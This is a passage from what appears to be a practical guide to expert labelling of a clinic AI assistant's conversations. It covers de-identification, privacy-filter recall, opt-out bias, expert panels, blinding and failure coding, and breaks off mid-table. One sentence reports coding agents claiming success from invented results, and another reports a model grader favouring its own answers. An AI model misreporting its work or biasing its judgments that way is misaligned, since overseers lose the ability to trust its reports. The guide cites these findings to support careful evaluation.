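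Properly de-identified information falls outside the rule, and a clinic can de-identify information in two ways. Under *Safe Harbor*, it removes 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The clinic also must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under *Expert Determination*, someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents why. Safe Harbor is easier to apply, but Expert Determination may let the clinic keep the number of days between starting a new tablet and developing a rash, which a nurse often needs to know.

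### How a filter masks identifiers

Removing identifiers from 400 transcripts by hand is slow, and someone has to read every transcript unmasked. OpenAI uses a program called Privacy Filter to mask identifiers, and in April 2026 it released a version that anyone can download and use. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the clinic could mask its transcripts without sending them to anyone. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how it works.

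The filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means the token isn't part of an identifier. The other 32 combine eight categories of identifier with four positions, because a token can begin an identifier, continue it, end it, or be the whole of it. The categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone (such as a date of birth), account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

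In a second step, the filter compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that follows the rules. If it took the most likely label for each token separately, it could mark an address as ending before it begins. In "call Maya Chen", it should mark "Maya" as the beginning of a name and "Chen" as the end. The clinic's own software then handles the marked words, for example by replacing them with a placeholder for a private person.

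The clinic can adjust this second step. If the filter is made more likely to mark words as the start or continuation of an identifier, it catches more real identifiers (higher recall) but also masks more harmless words (lower precision). The opposite setting leaves more of the text readable but misses more identifiers. High recall makes sense for transcripts that leave the building. For the clinic's own nurses, who could look the patient up anyway, readable text probably matters more.

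In *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter*, OpenAI reports recall of 98.08% and precision of 96.79% on a corrected version of a large benchmark of artificial text. To correct the benchmark, OpenAI had a language model review the words that the filter had marked and the benchmark had not. People checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them. The correction raised precision from 94.0% but hardly changed recall. OpenAI didn't correct the benchmark for words that it had marked and the filter had not, because the language model's decisions about those words matched people's only 85% of the time.

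### How much gets through

A filter with 98% recall can still leave identifiers in many transcripts. Suppose each of the clinic's 400 transcripts contains ten identifiers, and the filter catches each one with a probability of 98.08%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.9808¹⁰, or about 82%. About 18% of the transcripts, or roughly 70 of the 400, would therefore still contain at least one identifier.

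The number depends on those assumptions. A short conversation about ibuprofen might contain only two identifiers, in which case about 15 of the 400 transcripts would keep one. Misses also tend to cluster, because a patient with an unusual name may type it five times and the filter may miss it each time. The filter would still miss about 77 of the 4,000 identifiers on average, but in fewer transcripts. OpenAI measured recall by token, so a miss might be only part of an identifier, such as a house number without its street.

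The bigger concern is that the filter's recall may be lower at a clinic than on the benchmark. OpenAI also tested the filter on SPY, a collection of artificial medical consultations and legal questions. Without further training, recall fell to 79.5%, partly because SPY contains unusual kinds of account number. Training the filter on some of SPY's examples improved it quickly. The table applies the same arithmetic to each result, again assuming ten identifiers per transcript and independent misses.

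| Test text and preparation | Recall | Transcripts that keep an identifier | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, corrected | 98.1% | 18% | about 70 |
| SPY, no extra training | 79.5% | 90% | about 360 |
| SPY, trained on 1% of its training examples | 87.1% | 75% | about 300 |
| SPY, trained on 10% | 96.0% | 34% | about 130 |
| SPY, trained on 50% | 98.2% | 17% | about 66 |

A clinic that downloads the filter and uses it unchanged could get results much closer to the second row than the first. OpenAI uses a version tuned for its own work, so none of these rows shows how well that version masks the conversations in Project Lily.

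Chat poses problems for the filter that ordinary documents don't. In one of OpenAI's stress tests, the filter caught 91.9% of phone-number tokens when the words before the number identified it, as in "This is my home landline number", but only 31.8% when the number stood alone. Patients often send a number alone because the assistant has just asked for it. The clinic should run the filter on the whole transcript rather than on each message separately, so that the filter can use the assistant's question as context. The filter also caught a smaller share when people wrote digits as words or put unusual spaces in a number.

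Some patients would get less protection than others. In a test of simple sentences with a clue before the identifier, the filter's recall was 95.6% in English, 75.9% in Urdu and 74.1% in Bengali. OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. If the clinic serves many Bengali speakers, an average over all its patients could hide the lower recall in Bengali.

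OpenAI says the filter helps reduce personal data but does not guarantee anonymity. It recommends testing the filter on local text and keeping human review in medical and legal work. The clinic could have a nurse who is already entitled to see the originals mark every identifier in 50 transcripts, then compare her marks with the filter's. If there are 500 identifiers and the filter misses 10, its recall is 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, or more if the misses cluster. The 50 transcripts should include some in each language that patients commonly use.

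The hidden steps in a trace also need masking. When the assistant looks up an appointment, the calendar may return the patient's full name, date of birth and record number, even if the patient typed none of them. These details usually come in fixed fields, so ordinary code can delete them more reliably than a language model can find them in a message.

### Identification without identifiers

Suppose a woman tells the clinic's assistant that she is the only female firefighter at the village station. She has had panic attacks since the fire at the mill, when the local paper interviewed her, and has just found out that she is pregnant. She asks whether she should keep taking sertraline, an antidepressant.

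Her message contains nothing from the filter's eight categories, such as a name, address, phone number or date. But anyone in the village would know who she is, and a stranger who knew the area could find the interview in a few minutes. The filter would probably leave the message untouched even if it worked perfectly, because OpenAI trained it to focus on personal identifiers and often to preserve context that isn't strongly tied to one person.

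The US rules cover such cases. The Department of Health and Human Services' guidance on de-identification gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Combined with almost any other detail, such as an age, that occupation would identify the patient. A clinic that knows the record includes it can't treat the record as de-identified just because the name is gone. Applying this rule to conversations requires somebody to read them and notice such details.

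To judge the reply, the nurse needs to know about the pregnancy, the panic attacks and the sertraline, but not the job, the mill or the newspaper. If the woman had asked about a cough instead, the fire would be the most important fact in her message. It is hard to write a fixed list of details to remove, because whether a detail is needed depends on the question, and sometimes only the expert can tell.

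De-identification also depends on what people do with the data once they have it. In its 2026 privacy policy, OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. The clinic can put the same promise in its reviewers' contracts. In a small town, reviewers will eventually recognise a patient by accident, so the clinic should also tell them what to do when that happens. The simplest rule is to stop reading, return the conversation and tell nobody who the patient was.

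### What masking takes from the expert

OpenAI notes that in medical and legal work, masking too much can remove context that reviewers need. The sample email in its announcement shows two ways this could happen. The filter replaces both the recipient, Jordan, and the sender, Maya Chen, with the same placeholder. It also masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anybody.

In an office email, neither change matters much. But suppose a father asks the clinic's assistant about paracetamol doses for his children, a toddler called Ben and a nine-year-old called Sam, and the assistant later gives Sam's dose for Ben. If the software has replaced both names with the same placeholder, the nurse can't see the mistake. Numbered placeholders solve this, as long as each person keeps their own number throughout the conversation.

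Dates need similar care. If a patient started penicillin on 2 June and got a rash on 4 June, deleting both dates would hide the two-day gap from the nurse. The clinic can instead move every date by the same random number of days, which keeps the gap but hides the real dates. This wouldn't satisfy Safe Harbor, which requires removing the dates altogether, but it might pass an expert's determination. Ages are harder to disguise. A ten-year band is enough for most adults, but a fever in a two-month-old baby needs urgent assessment, while the same fever in a four-year-old often doesn't. If the software changes both ages to "under 5", it removes the fact that decides the label.

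A nurse may pass a dangerous reply because the masking removed the danger sign, or fail a good one because the assistant now seems to have ignored a detail or made one up. Missing context also tends to make experts disagree more, although the research on this did not test redaction. The clinic should let nurses mark a conversation as impossible to judge because of masking, and count how often they do. If they mark 5 of 400 conversations, someone entitled to see the originals can label those five, but if they mark 60, the masking removes too much for this purpose.

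### Other ways to let experts judge

The clinic can mask conversations lightly if it limits who reads them and where. Its own nurses already handle patients' records and have a professional duty of confidentiality, so they can read conversations nearly whole. They can judge anything in the text and, where the clinic allows it, check the patient's history. This is probably the best arrangement for the clinic, but it is less comfortable for patients, some of whom will have told the assistant something they were avoiding telling the nurse they see every month. The clinic can reduce this problem by masking names even for its own staff and by giving conversations to nurses who don't treat those patients.

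When the clinic needs outside experts, such as a cardiologist for questions about heart medicines, it can have them read the conversations in a locked review room, which can be a physical room or a restricted computer session. They can't copy, download or photograph the text, and the system logs what they open. They can judge almost as much as a nurse on the staff can. The room helps prevent leaks, but a cardiologist who knows the firefighter will still recognize her. The work is also slower, and the clinic can't email the worst examples to the developers who have to fix the assistant. The developers may have to work from the expert's description or from a rewritten case.

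Patients can also volunteer their conversations. With informed consent, experts can read everything and the clinic can ask the patient what happened next, which no other arrangement allows. But volunteers differ from other patients, and people who know their conversations will be read may leave out embarrassing symptoms. Recruiting people to act out invented illnesses, as Bean and colleagues did with their medical scenarios, avoids exposing anyone's real health information but doesn't show what real patients would have asked. Both methods are good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often they occur.

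A language model could instead rewrite real conversations to make the people in them unrecognisable. It might turn the firefighter into a shop worker and the mill fire into a car accident. This removes clues that a filter leaves behind, but the expert then reads another model's version of the evidence instead of the original. If the rewriting model cut "all at once" from the headache conversation, it would delete the reason for the failure, and a nurse who saw only the rewritten version could not tell, because it would still read well. Before relying on this method, the clinic would need to have nurses label both versions of the same conversations and check that the labels match. It would need different nurses for each version or a long gap between readings.

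Fully synthetic transcripts, which a model writes from scratch, carry the least risk for patients. Experts can use them to practise, to test a rubric or to agree on what counts as a missed emergency. But like written test cases, they can't show how often the assistant fails real patients.

Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study conversations without reading them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few people, since the description of a group of three might make someone recognisable, and it checks the descriptions for any remaining private details. Analysts can then see, for instance, what share of conversations concerned a given kind of task.

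Like other kinds of clustering, Clio's could help the clinic decide where to sample and reduce how many conversations people read. But experts would still have to read some, because they can't label a reply they can't see, and the first summary would leave out the words that mattered in the headache conversation. The clinic could instruct the summarising model to report whether the assistant missed an emergency, but the model would then be acting as an automatic grader, and the clinic would still have to check it against experts' labels.

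The clinic might have its own nurses read most of the sample on its own system, with light masking, the full trace and no export. It could use the review room for questions that need a specialist, and reserve heavy masking for the few conversations that have to be sent outside the clinic.

### The patients who say no

People should be able to refuse to let experts read their conversations, but this makes the sample less representative because people don't refuse at random. A patient has more reason to refuse after asking about an abortion, an addiction or a violent partner than after asking about opening hours, and bad answers to these sensitive questions may do particular harm.

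Suppose patients who have opted out account for 4,000 of the clinic's 20,000 monthly conversations. The assistant fails in 13% of those, or 520, and in 5% of the other 16,000, or 800. That makes 1,320 failures, or 6.6% of all conversations. But the nurses can sample only from the 16,000, so they would estimate a failure rate of 5%, and nearly 40% of the failures would be in conversations they may not read. Labelling more conversations would make their estimate more precise, but it wouldn't bring it closer to 6.6%.

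The clinic can't know the 13%, but it can work out how much it might matter. If none of the unread conversations failed, the overall rate would be 4%, and if all of them did, it would be 24%. This range requires no assumptions about the unread conversations, but it is too wide to be of much use. A more practical check is to suppose that the unread conversations failed twice as often as the others, which gives an overall rate of 6%. If the clinic would make the same decisions at 5% and 6%, moderate bias from opt-outs isn't its main problem.

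If its notice to patients allows, the clinic can also compare the opted-out group with the rest on facts that don't require anyone to read a message, such as the time of day, the number of turns and whether the assistant handed the conversation to a nurse. If long conversations make up 30% of the opted-out group and only 10% of the rest, the clinic can give long conversations more weight in its estimate, just as it weighted flagged and unflagged ones. This corrects for length but not for patients' reasons for refusing, which may matter most.

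OpenAI's exclusions would distort a sample in the same way. By default, OpenAI excludes business, education and healthcare workspaces, as well as temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most private questions. Conversations from users who have opted out are included only if the user presses a thumbs button, so the sample would contain only the ones those users felt strongly enough to rate. A careful analyst would leave these conversations out of any estimated rate, or at least count them separately.

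The default setting has the largest effect on who ends up in the sample. If patients have to switch sharing on, many who wouldn't mind sharing will never do so, and the clinic may be left with its most enthusiastic users. An opt-out gives a more complete sample, but it includes people who never noticed the choice. It seems defensible where the law allows it, provided that the clinic's own nurses read the conversations and patients can't miss the notice. The argument for asking first is much stronger for a company that sends whole conversations to outside contractors, and the company should accept the less representative sample that results. Under either default, the clinic should publish the share of conversations it couldn't sample next to its failure rate, because a 5% rate may not hold for all patients' conversations when a fifth of them are missing.

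## Choosing and preparing the experts

Reading the 400 conversations in the sample would take nurses about 20 hours, time they would otherwise spend with patients. Receptionists or paid online workers would be cheaper, so the clinic should first find out whether nurses would label the conversations differently from them.

### Whether expertise changes the labels

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. Ten lay people per field and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, but with lay people 80% in both fields. The experts agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4, 75% of the time among dietitians and 72% among psychologists.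 Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The evidence is limited because the gap amounts to four or five of the 25 questions in each field, and the study compares experts with lay people only through each group's agreement with an old model.

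*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts, a pool of online workers and several language models labelled the same 200 conversations. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the online workers.

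The workers were also too generous, with higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts thought a reply dismissed someone's feelings, at least one worker thought it validated or understood them. Workers on one set of conversations had an hour of training, but they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other on whether a reply explored the person's feelings.

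In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. But the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, and the lay people rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so part of the difference may come from what each group was asked to rate.

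Newer automatic graders still differ from experts on clinical answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare four AI systems' answers to questions that physicians had asked at work. Language models given the same task generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), average agreement with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. These figures are rough because, with four systems, swapping two adjacent ones changes the score by a third of a point.

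The clinic can run its own test cheaply by having two nurses and two receptionists label the same 50 conversations independently. If the nurses differ from each other on 5 conversations and the receptionists differ from the nurses on 6, clinical training adds little. If the receptionists differ from the nurses on 15, it adds a lot. The clinic should also read the disputed conversations, because one missed emergency matters more than several disagreements about tone.

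### What a trained non-expert can judge

Trained non-experts can judge some qualities of a reply well. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the workers with an hour's training agreed closely with the experts (0.70) on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. Lay people may be better than experts at predicting how a reply feels to its recipient. On six of nine questions about feeling supported, the online workers' ratings were closer than the experts' to the ratings of the people who had asked for support. Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may simply have rated too kindly.

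Outsiders can also spot many product faults. Husain and Shankar, in the hamel.dev guide, report that some chatbots in specialised fields mishandled several short messages sent in a row, or didn't ask a follow-up question when a request was obviously vague. Partial expertise is sometimes enough. The company AnkiHub hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate how its system handled medical content. Adobe has moved from experts to a wider pool of annotators for its assistant.

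At the clinic, receptionists are the experts on bookings. They can check whether the calendar shows the appointment the assistant promised, probably better than a nurse can. But a patient may mention chest pain while asking for an appointment, so receptionists should pass along any conversation that mentions a symptom or a medicine.

### One expert or a panel

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as good. This avoids conflicting labels and long meetings, and gives developers one coherent standard. It is also fast. *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (hamel.dev, 2025) suggests that this person spend at least 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. Husain and Shankar accept that a company working across several fields or cultures may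 need more people, but they think that needing five experts to judge one interaction suggests the product is trying to do too much.

Medical and legal studies more often use several experts, because one expert's bias can't be detected unless someone else labels the same cases. Suppose the clinic's lead nurse fails 6.6% of conversations and an equally qualified colleague would fail 9%. The margin of 2.5 points calculated earlier covers only the chance involved in sampling conversations, not differences between nurses. If only the lead nurse labels, the clinic won't learn that the measured failure rate depends partly on her judgment.

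That matters less if the clinic only wants to know whether the assistant is improving. A nurse who is equally strict in March and April can detect a change even if both of her rates are too low. But her standard may drift, and if she leaves, her successor's labels won't be comparable with hers.

Using several experts doesn't automatically provide a check on their labels either. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a language model for legal, tax and journalistic work, advise matching experts to narrow specialties, since a good cardiologist may not be competent to judge a question about cancer. Feng and colleagues matched their physicians to questions across 30 specialties. The clinic might send questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist and questions in Bengali to a nurse who knows the language and the culture. But if each expert labels different conversations,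 each is effectively a benevolent dictator for their own share, and the clinic still can't measure their error.

For the clinic, it seems best to have the lead nurse set the standard and label all 400 conversations, and a second nurse independently label a random 100 of them. The second set of labels adds only five hours of work and shows how much the results depend on who labels the conversations.

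### The panel that rated Penda Health's visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a much larger panel of 108 physicians. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, and its tool AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Early in 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The researchers then asked the physicians to rate the records from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

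OpenAI selected the physicians in several steps that tested their performance. Most worked in general, family, emergency, internal or children's medicine, and 29 were from Kenya. They knew that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, but not that the study concerned an AI tool or which clinicians had used it.

Each physician saw a record without the patient's identifying details and rated four parts of the visit from 1 to 5: history-taking, investigations (such as blood tests), diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The physicians also ticked specific failures, such as a missing diagnosis. To prepare them, three physician investigators agreed on an example of every score on every scale. The panel also had training by video call, regular office hours for questions, and clarifications when something was ambiguous.

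Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, about a quarter, and each of the others had one physician rater. The table shows the panel's agreement and the results for the main study period, 1 March to 18 April, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Ratings within one point | Kappa for "error or not" |
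|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11 | 77.8% | 0.26 |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 28 | 66.0% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18 | 69.1% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 14 | 67.1% | 0.22 |

Agreement was low for such a well-prepared panel. The "within one point" column overstates agreement because it counts a 2 and a 3 as a match, even though only the 2 records an error. Kappa avoids this problem, and it never reached 0.3.

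The comparison between the two groups can still be valid with this much disagreement. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their inconsistency affected both groups alike and would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But one physician's label on one visit is much less reliable than the group comparison. The clinic's reference set depends on individual labels, so a kappa of 0.25 would be a bigger problem for the clinic than it was for Penda.

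A more serious concern is that the physicians rated records, not the visits themselves. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Fuller notes may have made the care look better than it was, especially for history-taking, which improved most. Patients' own reports didn't settle this. About a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality, since they were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the physicians thought Penda had given them inappropriate medicines.

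OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Two of its models also rated the records, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. Because OpenAI has an interest in the result, the blinded physicians' ratings are more persuasive than the models'.

Penda's panel judged what clinicians did with an AI tool's advice, without seeing the advice itself. The clinic's nurses will instead read the patient's own words and the assistant's exact reply, so they depend less on someone else's notes. But no clinician reviewed the reply before it reached the patient, so the nurses have to judge whether it was safe if the patient simply followed it.

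### Preparing the experts

The appendix to *Thomson* describes how to prepare experts. The team drafts a guide, checks it for common flaws, and chooses a varied practice batch with plenty of difficult cases. Each expert labels the batch alone. The group then compares labels, discusses the differences and revises the guide before anyone starts on the full sample. After the full round, the team measures agreement and sends back only the disputed items, and a neutral expert appointed in advance settles any deadlock. Chen and colleagues think the order of the steps matters most, particularly labelling alone before any discussion. If the lead nurse explains her view first, the others may adopt it, and the group won't notice where the guide is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues base this advice on their own experience and did not measure the procedure against a simpler one.

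The check for flaws draws on Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*. They collected 227 guides for human evaluators from papers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022, and found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. Others included bias towards a particular result, missing instructions for borderline cases, assumed knowledge, needlessly rigid instructions and neglect of ethical issues. Trained students identified the flaws with good agreement (kappa 0.72). The study didn't measure how much the flaws distorted the labels, so the result doesn't mean that 77% of evaluations were wrong, but it is a good reason to test a guide before using it.

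A clinic's guide could easily contain several of these flaws. The instruction "Fail unsafe replies" leaves each nurse to decide what "unsafe" means. The guide may not cover a reply that recommends emergency care, but only after three paragraphs about paracetamol. It may assume that nurses can read a tool call, or mention that the assistant's new version should be safer. Chen and colleagues have a language model draft the guide, revise the draft by hand, and then ask a model to look for remaining flaws. The manual revision is needed because more than half of the guides that GPT-3.5 wrote for Ruan and colleagues were also flawed.

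The clinic could have the experts practise on 30 conversations, including the one about the sudden headache, a few about ordinary headaches, and some bookings where the patient mentions a symptom in passing. Practice sessions like this have measurably raised agreement between labellers elsewhere. They also show whether the guide works for people who didn't write it.

A qualifying test matters most when the clinic hires strangers. *ALFA* (2025) recruited self-described health professionals on Prolific, a website for finding study participants. It gave them four test questions worth five points in total, with the hardest counting double, and required more than two points to pass. Only 12 of the 40 people passed. Some of the others may have been real professionals who found the questions hard or rushed them, but a job title on a profile clearly wasn't enough to show that someone could do the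 work.

The test should use clear cases, such as a dangerous reply that any competent nurse would fail. If it includes borderline cases, it will select nurses who think like the person who wrote it. Those nurses will agree more often, but their labels may be no more accurate.

After training, the clinic can check a nurse's consistency by slipping conversations she has already labelled back into her queue a few weeks later. If she relabels 20, one or two changes would be normal, but six would suggest that the guide is unclear or her standard has changed. The clinic can also insert cases with settled labels. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), for example, each of six medical experts labelled a set of 200 answers that included 15 control items.

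### Blinding and conflicts of interest

When the clinic compares two versions of its assistant, nurses shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. The clinic should remove version names and dates and shuffle the conversations. It should keep the time of day, because "ring the clinic" is poor advice at midnight. It should also hide thumbs ratings, warning signals and the other nurse's labels. In *LiveClin* (2026), senior physicians reviewed other physicians' assessments of exam questions and disagreed with them in only 8.7% of cases. The seniors could see the earlier assessments, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than the same level of agreement between independent reviewers would be.

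Experts can still recognise a version by its writing style. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and other people rated answers from therapists and language models, and guessed correctly who had written them more often than chance. Their guesses didn't appear to affect the ratings systematically, since people who correctly identified the models' answers still rated them higher. But a nurse who had campaigned against the clinic's new version might be less neutral after recognising it.

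Familiarity can also bias experts without their noticing. The best-rated system in Feng and colleagues' study was OpenEvidence, a medical search tool whose maker had supplied the questions and emailed the survey to physicians. The researchers hid the systems' names, displayed all the answers in the same format and randomised their order. But about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and might have preferred its style out of habit. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, though by a smaller margin, so habit is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

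The clinic should ask its experts about such interests before they start. Whoever wrote the assistant's instructions shouldn't label its replies, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. A nurse who worries that the assistant will replace her also has an interest, but excluding everyone with an opinion about AI would leave nobody to do the labelling. It is more practical to record these interests and compare how often each nurse marks the assistant as failing on the same conversations.

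### Cost and fatigue

Expert labelling is expensive, but a careful small sample is affordable. *LiveClin* used 239 physicians for a total of about 1,772 hours at $24 an hour. This cost about $42,300, or $23 for each set of questions that passed. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 for 25 comparisons with written reasons, and paid lay people $12 an hour.

The lead nurse needs 20 hours to label 400 conversations, and the second nurse needs 5 hours to label 100. Practice adds 5 hours if the nurses each label 30 conversations and then spend an hour discussing them together. At an assumed $50 an hour, the clinic pays $1,500 in total. If the sample contains 68 failures, as in the earlier example, each one costs about $22 to find.

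Tired nurses may skim, and after a long run of good replies they may expect the next one to pass. Very fast labels are one warning sign. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds per rating, and the researchers excluded 18 ratings that took less than 10 seconds. The clinic could send back any long conversation that a nurse labelled in 15 seconds.

An hour, or about 20 conversations, is a sensible initial limit for a labelling session, and the clinic can check whether it is short enough. If conversations appear in random order, the nurses should find about as many failures in the second halves of their sessions as in the first. If they found 45 of the 68 failures in the first halves and only 23 in the second, they would probably be missing failures as they tired, and the clinic should shorten the sessions.

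## Recording what the experts see

The lead nurse now has 400 conversations to read. She records what she finds in an empty text box on a form and adds headings later. If the form offered only pass and fail, the clinic would learn that 68 conversations failed but not what to fix. If it offered a ready-made list of mistakes, she would put each mistake under the nearest heading, and nobody would notice the kinds missing from the list.

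### Free notes

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares this step to keeping a journal. The expert reads each trace and describes any problem in her own words, a method social scientists use on interviews and call open coding. Husain and Shankar suggest noting the first thing that went wrong, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. For example, if the assistant mistakes the patient's father for the patient in the first turn, every dose it then suggests may be wrong, and five notes about doses would make one mistake look like five. An expert with more time can also tag each independent failure.

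In an invented conversation of six turns, a woman asks how to renew her contraceptive pill, and the assistant explains. She then asks whether the pill can cause cramp, because her left calf has been sore since Sunday. The assistant replies that cramp is common and suggests stretching. In the third turn she adds that the calf is swollen and warm, and the assistant tells her to rest the leg and offers a routine appointment. She takes one on Thursday, three days away. In the fifth turn she mentions she was out of breath on the stairs this morning and asks whether to keep taking the pill. The assistant says breathlessness has many causes and she can carry on until Thursday. She thanks it, and it confirms the booking.

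Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots. A sore, swollen, warm calf suggests a clot in the leg, and breathlessness suggests that part of it has reached the lungs, which can be fatal. The nurse writes only the free note on her first reading and fills in the other fields once the clinic has agreed on its categories.

| Field | The nurse's entry |
|---|---|
| Free note | Turn 2: one sore calf, on the pill, doesn't ask about swelling or breathing. Turn 3: she mentions swelling anyway and gets a routine slot. Turn 5: now breathless, could be a clot in the lung. Told to wait till Thursday. |
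| First failure | Turn 2: did not ask for needed information |
| Failure category | Missed an emergency |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Written reason | Breathlessness with a swollen calf needs emergency care now. The reply leaves her at home for three days. |
| Severity | Critical: could cause death or lasting harm if the patient follows the advice |

If the nurse had stopped at the first failure, the clinic would have counted this conversation as a missing question. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write code and run commands. They looked back over each whole run to find the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure, which wasn't always the first. It also tended to come well before any visible sign of trouble. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but half showed no sign of it until about step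 16.

The clinic needs to record both the first failure and the worst one. The first is useful to the developers, because a question in the second turn would probably have revealed the swelling. The worst determines how urgent the fix is. A workable rule is to file each conversation under a missed emergency if it contains one, and otherwise under its first failure.

Severity, like the verdict, depends on the advice rather than the outcome. A simple scale of critical, high, medium and low is enough to start with, although some companies, such as Adobe, also consider whether the user would notice the error. The nurse should write down what the patient needed and what the reply did instead, so that a colleague can check the verdict without guessing what the nurse meant.

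### What only the trace shows

Some replies are right by luck. Suppose a father asks how much paracetamol to give his daughter and doesn't mention her age. The assistant gives the dose for a four-year-old, and in his next message he says that she is four. A nurse who looks only at the outcome would pass the reply. But the trace shows that the assistant copied the dose from a worked example on the clinic's page, so it would have given the same answer to a father with a one-year-old.

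Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that calls similar successes by coding agents "lucky passes". The clinic should fail the paracetamol reply, since the assistant answered without the information it needed. The nurse can record the harmless outcome in a separate field, so that the developers don't look for a child who received the wrong dose.

In other cases the assistant does its job and the patient still gets bad advice. Suppose a man who takes insulin asks whether to skip breakfast before a blood test. The assistant finds the clinic's page on blood tests and correctly repeats its instruction to fast for twelve hours. But the clinic dropped that rule last year without updating the page, and a long fast can be dangerous for someone on insulin. The conversation fails because the patient received unsafe advice. The nurse labelling it should record the retrieved page as the main cause,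 even though a better assistant might also have asked him to check with a nurse.

If the expert records only "wrong advice about fasting", the developers may spend a week rewriting the assistant's instructions when somebody could correct the source page in five minutes. Naming the page also lets the clinic search its traces for other patients who received the same advice.

The assistant's account of what it did also needs checking against the trace. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on invented results. These were coding agents working on hard tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an assistant would do this when booking clinic appointments.

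### From notes to categories

After the free notes, the team does axial coding, which means grouping similar notes into failure categories and defining each one. Husain and Shankar consider this the most important step. Notes such as "never asked which tablets", "should have checked if pregnant" and "didn't ask how long" can go under "did not ask for needed information". A language model can propose the groups, but an expert should decide on them, because two notes with similar wording may describe different dangers.

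A definition should also state what the category excludes. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), Dunivin, Noori and colleagues tightened their definitions and added examples of near misses before giving them to a language model, and people need the same help. The clinic might write: "The advice depends on a fact that the patient has not given and the assistant has not asked for. Do not use this when the reply sends the patient straight to emergency care, because questions would cause delay."

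The best test of a category is whether all the problems in it need the same fix. "Bad advice" is too broad because it would combine the missing question about the sore calf with the outdated page about fasting, which need different fixes. "Did not ask about calf swelling" is too narrow to be worth counting.

Suppose the nurses sort their 68 failures into five categories. Each flagged failure still represents 10 failures in the month, and each unflagged one represents 90.

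| Failure category | Flagged | Unflagged | Failures read | Estimated failures in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same unhelpful answer | 24 | 0 | 24 | 240 |
| Booking went wrong | 18 | 1 | 19 | 270 |
| Passed on a wrong clinic page | 12 | 2 | 14 | 300 |
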